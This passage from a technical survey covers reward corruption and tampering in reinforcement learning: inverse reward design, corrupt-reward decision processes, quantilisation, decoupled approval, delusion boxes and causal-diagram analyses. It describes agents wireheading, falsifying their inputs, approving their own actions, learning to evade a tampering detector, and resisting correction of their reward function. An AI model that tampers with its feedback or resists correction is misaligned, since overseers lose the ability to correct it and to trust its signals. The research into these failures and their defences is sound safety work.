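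Tampering by other people causes more trouble. If there is a 5% chance that someone has already short-circuited the sensor, every action might lead to a state where B and C disagree, so the robot would not be allowed to do anything, even stand still. Everitt and Hutter rule this out by assuming that at least one action is always allowed, and that the channel is not corrupted unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. They ask whether the condition could hold on average instead of in every state. In this example, the condition would also need some tolerance, because the averages would differ slightly. The probability of a 1 after cleaning would be 0.81 under B and 0.8 under C.

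The constraint can also allow too much, because it compares only the probabilities of signals. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a fault that swaps good and bad rewards. In the clean-room example, their definition allows this swap only if the robot considers the two hypotheses equally likely, because the probability of a 1 then stays at 0.5. A robot that cleaned the room with its sensor reversed would become certain of the opposite of what its designers wanted. The theorem shows only that the robot would expect to gain nothing by reversing the sensor. The theorem also covers only one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work.

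### A written reward function as evidence

Everitt and Hutter assume that an uncorrupted reward signal gives the exact value of a state. But if the designer chose the wrong reward function, even an uncorrupted signal will be misleading. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function itself as an observation about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

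In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered, and her reward function gives it no reason to avoid the lava.

The robot needs a likelihood for the reward function Alice wrote, given the one she intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a path by its features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and a reward function by the weight it puts on each feature. Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the ones Alice wrote. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths the robot would take on the training map if it followed w̃. Then

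P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

The product w*·φ̃ measures how good the robot's training behaviour is by Alice's true standard, and β represents how skilled she is at choosing rewards. If one reward function leads to training behaviour worth 2 points more than another's, she is about seven times as likely to write it when β is 1, and equally likely to write either when β is 0.

To apply Bayes' theorem, the robot also has to consider the other reward functions Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how a listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The calculation takes a lot of computation because the robot must solve a planning problem for each alternative. The researchers approximated it either by using a random sample of alternatives or by having the robot reason as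 if it had watched Alice demonstrate the training behaviour β times.

No path on the training map crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes. Two candidates for the true reward that differ only in their weight for lava therefore have the same likelihood. The robot learns about the value of dirt and grass, but its belief about lava doesn't change from its prior. It is right to remain uncertain, because Alice's tests gave her no reason to think about lava.

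### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but its reward weight for lava was meaningless. In another, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every terrain in training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The hardest versions had no lava indicator. The robot instead observed 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The reward function came either from a regression on those numbers or from a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets.

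The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward function literally. The classifier version was much harder for both robots, partly because the classifier could mistake a lava square for a target before the robot evaluated it.

Uncertainty about the reward did not produce this caution by itself. A robot that maximises expected reward uses only the average weight for lava, so if that average is zero, it drives straight through. The robot in the experiment instead sampled possible weights from its posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. Like the worst-case robot that never opened the door to the hall, it would avoid a new kind of terrain even if it were valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot ask the designer.

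The worst-case rule also depends on where the designers set each feature's zero point. Adding the same amount to a feature for every path doesn't change which path has the highest expected reward, but it can change which path has the best worst case. In the paper's preliminary tests, comparing each path with average behaviour in training worked best.

No human designers took part; the researchers drew the written rewards at random in the simpler versions and chose them by hand in the others. Their likelihood treats Alice's errors as random, whereas real designers may repeatedly make the same mistake. The researchers also note that the method can't be expected to work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

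Later work kept the basic model but changed what the robot observes or knows. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each training environment and combines these functions as evidence about a single true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the robot must know which rewards the designer could have chosen and how she expected it to behave under each. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the written reward as a random draw that depends on the true one. It assumes that, given the true reward, the written one is independent of the environment the agent faces, so the model does not cover a designer who saw the lava and adjusted the reward.

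### The easy and hard problems of pointing to values

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski separates two problems that "wireheading" can cover, and calls the temptation to seize a reward signal the easy one. If the designers already know the right utility function, they can have the agent evaluate plans with its current copy of that function instead of predicting what its reward system will report later. A robot that values clean rooms would then reject a plan to short-circuit its sensor, because the plan would leave the room dirty.

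The problem is hard when the agent has to learn the utility function from people. Its definition of what people want must refer to something they do, such as pressing a button or answering a question, and the agent can usually influence that. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine a city run by an AI system that learns residents' preferences through a website. The system discovers that it can submit preferences itself and soon approves all its own actions. It has corrupted the evidence used to calculate its reward without changing the calculation.

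An agent may learn the wrong goal even from evidence that people provide honestly. Demski considers an agent that builds a model of the world and then learns from labelled examples which states in the model count as successful bridge-building. People supplied the labels, so the hypothesis that success means "what people labelled as bridge-building" always fits at least as well as the intended one. Counterexamples don't help, because people would have to label those too.

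The same problem could affect the cleaning robot. Suppose people label 200 rooms as clean or dirty and get two wrong. If the robot expects a 1% error rate, the hypothesis that "clean" means free of dirt gives those labels a probability of about 1 in 73,000, while the hypothesis that "clean" means "labelled clean in training" gives them a probability of 1. With 400 labels and four mistakes, the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis by more than five billion to one, enough to overcome a prior of one in a million.

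Everitt and Hutter found a similar hypothesis in their 2016 framework. A candidate utility function that assigns high utility to a high signal for its own sake fits every signal the agent could receive, whether or not the channel is reliable. They suggest allowing only candidates that ignore the sensor's state, or nearly ignore it, though they also think functions based on the signal itself might have too little prior weight to matter.

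As a remedy, Demski proposes getting human feedback on the hypotheses themselves, for example by asking people to classify made-up cases. A spotless room in an imaginary world without people is clean by the intended definition, even though nobody there has labelled it. People could classify such cases only if the agent could explain its model of the world in terms they understood, which Demski regards as a serious problem in its own right.

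The agent would also need a good likelihood for people's answers. Everitt and Hutter describe a robot that can make paper clips more easily than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a leading question to which almost anyone would answer "paper clips". A simple learner takes the answer as evidence that she prefers paper clips, while a better one learns nothing from it because she would have given the same answer whichever she preferred. Designers of the better learner need to model how people respond to leading questions as well as what they want.

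## When can the true reward be learned from a signal that may be corrupt?

In the examples so far, a value learner could connect signals to values because its designers knew how the channel behaved. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn about the true reward if it doesn't know where the signal is false.

### Corrupt-reward decision processes

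Their model extends the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. A corrupt-reward decision process adds a corruption function. If R(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes

R_obs(s) = C_s(R(s))

Here C_s is the corruption function for that state, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose standing in the shower short-circuits a cleaning robot's sensor and produces a signal of 1. Then C_shower turns every true reward into 1. In a room where the sensor works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged.

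A reward can be corrupt in this sense without a fault or an intruder. Everitt and colleagues also apply the model to an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained in 2016 on a boat-racing game. The agent found it could score about 20% more than a winning boat by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. The game ran as programmed, but its score was a false measure of what the designers wanted.

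In this model, the agent always knows which state it is in, and neither the true reward nor the corruption function changes over time. These assumptions simplify the problem, but repeated visits can't correct a false reward, because the agent observes the same reward of 1 every time it enters the shower.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the whole process. If the agent might face any process in some class, its worst-case regret is its highest regret across those processes.

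### Opposite rewards, identical signals

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for the case where any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. In that case, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each process with a mirror process that has the opposite true rewards. The true reward in state s becomes 1 − R(s), and the corruption function becomes C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). In the mirror process, the agent observes

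C′_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s))

This is exactly what it observes in the original, so any policy behaves the same way in both. If it can expect a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it can expect t − G in the mirror. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could expect in the original. The most that any policy could expect in the mirror is then t − m. The policy's regret is

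- M − G in the original, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.

These add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of M − m. If we start with the process in which M − m is largest, M − m is also the worst regret any policy can have, which proves the theorem.

For example, suppose the robot can either clean, with an observed reward of 0.8 per step, or stand in the shower, with an observed reward of 1.

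| | Cleaning | Standing in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in the original process | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror process | 0.2 | 1 |

A robot that always cleans has no regret in the original process and a regret of 0.8 per step in the mirror. A robot that always showers has the reverse. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.4 per step, which the robot can achieve by tossing a coin at each step.

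Most designers would dismiss the mirror process, under which they want the robot in the shower, but they can do so only because of what they already know. The two processes give every possible history the same probability, so a Bayesian agent's odds between them never change, and no signal it receives can test whether its prior is right.

### Few corrupt states, but almost total regret

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier. They divided the states into safe ones, where the designers know that the signal is true, and risky ones, of which at most q are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state indefinitely, and that high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, and at least 90% have one of at least 0.1.

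Even so, they found a class of such processes in which an ordinary reinforcement learner can have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states and the largest possible regret is 1 per step. More surprisingly, a Bayesian agent that treats the signal only as evidence and maximises its expected true reward can have the same regret, even if its prior gives every process in the class a positive weight.

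Suppose there are ten risky rooms, of which at most two are corrupt. The robot visits them all and observes a reward of 0.1 in Room 1, 0.2 in Room 2, and so on up to 1 in Room 10. It assigns corruption a low probability, so it stays in Room 10.

| | Room 1 | Rooms 2 to 9 | Room 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1 |
| True reward if no room is corrupt | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1 |
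| True reward if Rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt | 1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 |

If Rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt, the robot gets a true reward of 0.1 per step when it could get 1, so its regret is 0.9 per step forever. With a hundred rooms, the regret could be 0.99 per step.

A more suspicious prior doesn't remove the problem. If the robot distrusts a signal of 1 and settles in Room 9 instead, the class contains another process in which Room 9 is the room with a true reward of 0.1. The proof requires only that the robot strictly prefers some room once it has seen them all. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors lead to such a preference, though some very uniform ones may not.

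The robot's prior gave the bad process a positive weight, and nothing the robot observed ruled it out. All the processes that produce the same ten signals also predict the same future observations, so their relative weights never change. The robot that never opened the door to the hall had a similar problem, but exploration would have helped it, whereas this robot has already explored everything.

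The theorem concerns the worst case. Under the robot's prior, the bad process may be so improbable that Room 10 is an excellent choice, and that reasoning would usually be sound if faults were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues worry about the worst case because the false rewards in their examples are exactly where pursuing reward leads the agent. A random error in a racing game would probably not affect the best strategy, but an agent that searches for the highest score is likely to find the lagoon.

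### Checking a reward from somewhere else

The robot can learn about a room's reward only by being in that room. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". If being in the shower makes the sensor report a high reward for the shower, no observation from another room can contradict it.

They therefore consider decoupled feedback. In each state, the agent receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one. For instance, the robot could be in the kitchen when someone tells it how much showering is worth. A corrupt state can falsify any report the agent receives there, but not the reports it receives in other states.

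Suppose there are two states, the kitchen and the shower, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table lists the kitchen's reward first.

| Type of feedback | Reports in the kitchen | Reports in the shower | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, unknown) | (unknown, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

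With ordinary feedback, either of the two signals could be false, so the robot can rule out only (1, 0). With decoupled feedback, it can conclude that the answer is (0, 1), because any other answer would require false reports from both states, and the limit is one.

Two vantage points were enough here because they agreed. If the reports in the kitchen had been (0, 0) and those in the shower (0, 1), the robot would have known that one state was corrupt but not which. A third vantage point would have settled it by majority vote. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can determine the reward of a state when it can observe it from

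- at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- more than 2q states, so that the true reports always outnumber the false ones.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these conditions, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, then an agent that moves at random will learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. Their upper bound on that time is about 21 billion steps for ten states, four actions and a longest journey between states of five expected steps. A sensible agent should be much faster than one that moves at random.

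Under the same conditions, the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that seeks true reward tends to zero. The proof of this does use the positive weights. Everitt and colleagues show that a policy that first explores and then uses a standard learning algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than time in every process. If the Bayesian agent's regret grew in proportion to time in some process with positive weight, its average regret under its own prior would eventually exceed that policy's. This is impossible because the Bayesian agent chooses its actions to minimize that average.

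The conditions also suggest which sources of evidence would be useful. Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can receive them in many places. Human supervisors could evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, where the channel is safe. Watching people act is less reliable, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of states she could soon reach.

Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a robot can't learn a person's preference from her actions. They share an environment with two states, and whenever they are in State 2, the robot perceives her as trying to stay there. Two explanations predict the same observations. She may prefer State 2 but manage to stay only half the time, or she may prefer State 1 and manage to get there only half the time, while a sensor fault in State 2 makes the robot misread her actions. Nothing she does in State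 1 helps to distinguish these explanations. If the robot considers faults unlikely, it will stay in State 2, even though she may prefer State 1.

The majority vote works only if the false reports come from a few places. A sensor that fails in the shower fits this assumption, but a mistaken supervisor doesn't, because she would give the same wrong answer wherever the robot asked her. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human errors probably need different assumptions.

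### Choosing at random among good options

If the agent can't check its rewards against information from elsewhere, it can still avoid relying on the state with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Their agent visits every state, then chooses one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

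Suppose there are N states, of which at most q are corrupt. Because high rewards are common by assumption, at least (1 − δ)N states qualify. In the worst case, q of them have a true reward of zero and the rest have a true reward of δ, so the agent's expected reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N))

A higher δ improves the honest states in the draw but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the long-run regret per step to

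1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

With ten rooms and at most two corrupt, δ is about 0.55, so the robot picks at random from the five rooms with observed rewards from 0.6 to 1. If Rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt, its expected true reward is 0.62, compared with 0.1 for the robot that always goes to Room 10. If no room is corrupt, it gets 0.8 on average, 0.2 less than the robot that always goes to Room 10.

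An agent that randomises over actions can behave differently from one that randomises over states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that sometimes picks a random action will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A quantiliser picks one of the two states at random, so it has an even chance of ending up in the good one.

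They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action, and with a variant called softmax that chooses actions more randomly. The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps.

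| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 in every case, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. An agent that chose evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would average a true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilisers came close to this with two or four goal tiles, but with one, those with the two higher thresholds did much worse. Results varied widely between runs, since a quantiliser that draws the corrupt tile stays on it. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because most of the tiles have a reward of only 0.1.

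In most tasks, an agent can't collect reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantiliser that chooses among policies. They require these policies to get their rewards from different states, because otherwise the agent might only be choosing among many routes to the same corrupt state. They say this version is impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy.

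Simpler relatives of quantilisation have since appeared in systems that generate several candidate answers or actions and pick the one with the highest estimated score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a method that adds noise to this choice. If the errors in the scores are normally distributed, the average overestimate for the chosen answer approaches a finite limit as the number of candidates grows, whereas without the noise it keeps growing. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a similar idea on robot-control models by spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions.

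### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupling to neural network agents. These agents learn from approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is, including its later consequences. Since the supervisor has already considered those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest immediate approval.

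Approval alone doesn't prevent tampering. Suppose the robot can clean, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper with the feedback channel, which has a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. If the robot always receives feedback on the action it has just taken, it observes 1 for cleaning and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. If the robot cleans and tampers equally often, half of its feedback on each action will be 10 too high. The average feedback is then 6 for cleaning and 5 for tampering, so the robot learns to clean.

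Uesato and colleagues prove this for a standard learning method called policy gradients. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, k for the action the agent asks about, and d for the feedback it observes. After each step, the agent changes θ by

α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is a small positive number, π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. These directions average to zero over the agent's choice of k, because the probabilities always add up to one. If tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every k, its average effect on θ is therefore zero too.

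The proof fails if tampering raises the feedback only for questions about tampering. Suppose the robot has probability p of tampering, and tampering adds 10 to the feedback on tampering but nothing to the feedback on cleaning. The average feedback is then 10p for tampering and 1 for cleaning, so the robot learns to tamper if p is above 0.1 and to clean if p is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work in such cases if the agent rarely tampers at first, but they leave this for later research.

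The experiments used a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change it by pushing or throwing a block. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
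| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that doesn't plan ahead won't go looking for the blocks, though it will tamper if it comes across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining difference between this agent and the one with secure rewards. The tampering detector had caught an earlier agent every time it tampered, but the agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

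The experiments don't show that people could provide good enough approval, because Uesato and colleagues took the approval scores from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out, without seeing what they would lead to. *MONA* (2025) continues this line of work with agents that optimise only their next step and rely on the supervisor's approval to account for later consequences.

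### Rewards that are hidden instead of false

A channel can also fail by sending nothing. In a monitored Markov decision process, a "monitor" determines whether the agent observes its reward at each step, but the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. The monitor might be a supervisor who goes home in the evening or a sensor that covers only part of a building.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can observe the value of coins only after pressing a button, and pressing it reduces the agent's reward. An optimistic agent treats a small nearby coin as possibly worth as much as a large distant one, so it takes the small coin and never presses the button. To learn the best policy, it has to press the button despite the immediate loss of reward.

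*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) also covers cases in which the agent can never observe some of the rewards. As in the mirror construction, many processes then fit everything the agent could observe. Under the paper's algorithm, the agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what is on the left, so it assumes the snake and learns to go up.

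An agent this pessimistic from the start might never look for rewards that it could have observed. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore set aside some episodes in which the agent's only goal is to see new rewards. They prove that, with high probability, the agent will do almost as well as the policy with the best worst-case result on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest positive chance of seeing a reward, so learning could take up to twenty times as long with a supervisor who reports rewards 5% of the time as with one who always reports them. Their algorithm did better than the leading earlier method on 43 of 48 test problems and about as well on the other five.

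These results depend on the monitor never giving a false reward. This makes the problem much easier, because the agent knows which rewards are missing. Even then, some cases are impossible. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a process in which the agent never sees any reward "hopeless".

### Limits on the total amount of corruption

Other researchers let false rewards appear anywhere but limit how often they occur. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, assume that each reward has a probability ε, below one half, of being replaced by any number an adversary chooses. Their version of Q-learning estimates each action's average reward with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. It then rejects estimates that are still implausible. After T steps, the error in its long-term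 value estimates is roughly proportional to 1/√T + √ε.

More data reduces the 1/√T part but not the √ε part, and Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of this size. A small example similar to the mirror construction shows why. Suppose an agent sees a reward of 10 on 1% of steps and 0 on the rest. The rewards may all be genuine, with an average of 0.1, or the true reward may always be 0 and an adversary may have inserted the tens. With ε at 1%, the agent can't tell which, so any estimate of the average will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

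*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets an adversary falsify, with a separate probability, the agent's report of which state it has reached. Everitt and colleagues had listed corrupt state reports as an open question.

Another approach sets a total budget C for how much an adversary can change the rewards. For tasks with several steps, *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an earlier, weak limit on regret of about C√T + C² over T episodes. It gives what it describes as probably the first limit that depends on C only through an added term. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), regret of about √T + C is now achievable, and no algorithm can do substantially better. For a million episodes and a budget of 100, the limit falls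 from 110,000 to 1,100, ignoring constants. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that limits for bandit problems also went from multiplying by C to adding it, between 2018 and 2019.

The adversary is most dangerous if it sees the agent's action before changing the reward. Many bandit algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, to make up for the times they chose something else. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time, a false reward of 1 for that action counts as 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) presents an algorithm that withstands this attack if it is given the budget C. If d numbers describe each action, the algorithm's regret is about d√T + dC, and the dC term matches the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

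*Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) proves a limit of about U + √(UC), where U is small if the best actions are clearly better than the others. When the budget C is large, this is well below C. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't know where their actions lead. The result presumably doesn't contradict the lower limit because it counts the rewards as the adversary left them, so an agent gets credit for collecting false rewards. Designers who care about the true reward therefore need the guarantees that include the full C.

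None of these guarantees would help the robot in the shower. If the shower's true reward is 0 and its signal is 1, every step uses one unit of the corruption budget C. After a million steps in the shower, C is a million, so a regret limit of √T + C allows the robot to miss all the reward it could have earned. A random 1% error rate doesn't describe the shower either, because every signal there is false. Guarantees based on a budget also assume that someone else decides how much corruption there will be, but this robot can produce as much as it likes by staying in the shower.

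## Does doubt about the reward remove the motive to tamper with it?

A robot that maximises its reward signal will stand in the shower even if it knows the signal there is false. The faulty sensor in the shower was an accident, but a more capable agent could deliberately tamper with the signal, the information it is based on, or the people who teach the agent what to value.

### The delusion box

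Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave agents like AIXI a device for falsifying their own inputs. Everything the environment sends passes through this "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. The box initially changes nothing, but at each step the agent writes the box's program as part of its action.

A reinforcement learner can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), if we generously assume that a world without a box would always give a reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

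p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is 2/3 if honest work earns an average of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become as sure of the box as it needs to be.

As with the short-circuited sensor, the agent knows the rewards are false but collects them anyway. It can still observe the world, because it can replace the reward without changing the rest of the observation.

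Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. One has a goal defined by its observations, so it programs the box to show that the goal has been reached. Another tries to predict its inputs, so it makes the box produce something predictable. Both cut themselves off from the world. The third seeks knowledge and avoids constant use of the box because it learns little from inputs it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

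In the next setup, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a damaged agent always gets a reward of 0, while an intact one can use the box to get 1 forever. The best policy for a reinforcement learner is then the same as for an agent that only tries to survive.

### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's answer was to calculate utility from the agent's learned model, and *Model-based Utility Functions* tests this on a small example. The environment has three binary variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one has a 1% chance of deviating from it at each step. The agent observes two variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third, which is hidden. It can also overwrite both observations, which gives it a delusion box.

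The agent's expected utility is its probability of guessing correctly. If it keeps watching, it can always guess correctly, because the hidden variable copies the value that a visible one had a step earlier. If it overwrites its observations, it has to extrapolate from the last genuine ones, and breaks in the pattern accumulate. Under the paper's equations, a guess made after 100 steps of overwriting would be correct only about 66% of the time, so the agent does not tamper with its observations.

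In this case, uncertainty does give the agent a reason to protect its sensors, because it needs them to learn a fact that its utility depends on. Hibbard points out that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment. Once the agent has an accurate model, it can predict everything without further observations, so it places no value on them.

Hibbard gives examples but no general proof, and the utility function is still difficult to write. For instance, if designers specify "John Smith is healthy" before the agent has learned its model, the agent might find nothing in the model that matches. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot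 himself. That is true, but designers would notice such a failure more easily than an error that made a dirty room look clean to the agent.

### Which objectives create which incentives

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* separates the parts of a reward process. A program called the implemented reward function takes in information about the state and outputs a number, and a user may update the program over time. An agent could tamper with

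- the program or its output, for example by rewriting the code so that it always returns the maximum;
- the program's inputs, as a self-driving car would if it used a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination;
- the feedback that trains the program, for example by sending it a fake update.

The paper analyses these with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. A diagram can rule out such a reason but can't prove that the agent has one, since an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

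A standard reinforcement learner has a motive to tamper with its reward function because doing so can increase its later reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, which is to have the agent judge plans by its present reward function. This removes the direct motive, but an indirect one remains. Changing the reward function can change the agent's later actions, which affect how well the outcome scores under the present function. An agent that plans for this will try to keep its reward function as it is, even if the user wants to correct it. Designers can remove this motive too, by having the agent plan as though its present reward function will guide all its later actions.

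A grid world shows the difference. The user wants the agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1.

| Agent's objective | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
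| Observed reward | Sets both rewards to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Present reward function, planning for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Present reward function, ignoring later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | Diamonds |
| Intended reward, learned from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

The agent that ignores later changes doesn't seek correction or protect its reward function from accidents. It collects diamonds because its direct route happens to take it past the user.

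These results depend on assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Like the earlier value learner, the agent that learns from the user has no motive to deceive itself, because its doubt means it gains nothing from false data. Its only remaining motive is to make the data more informative. That is usually welcome, but the paper notes that an agent might interrogate the user by force to learn faster.

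### Rewards based on beliefs

In another grid world, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can step on a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A standard reinforcement learner fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area.

Judging the future by the present reward function doesn't help when the agent gives that function false inputs, because the function itself hasn't changed. The paper's solution, which develops Hibbard's, is to compute rewards from the agent's beliefs. Suppose the cleaning robot thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the room is clean, and then tapes a picture of a clean room over its camera. A reward function computed from the image alone returns 1, but one computed from the robot's beliefs still returns 0.2, because the robot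 remembers putting the picture there.

This works only if the reward function matches the way the model represents those beliefs. One version of the agent's predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version might use (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that hadn't changed with the model would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that planned for this might resist improvements to its own model. As before, the designers can remove this motive by having the agent ignore later changes when it plans.

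An agent's beliefs also can't contain more information than its history supports. If nothing the robot has observed or done indicates whether the room is clean, a reward based on its beliefs can't encourage cleaning. The motive to falsify inputs is strongest when the robot and its reward function use separate cameras, because the robot can then cover the reward function's camera without losing any information.

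### The outcome or the number?

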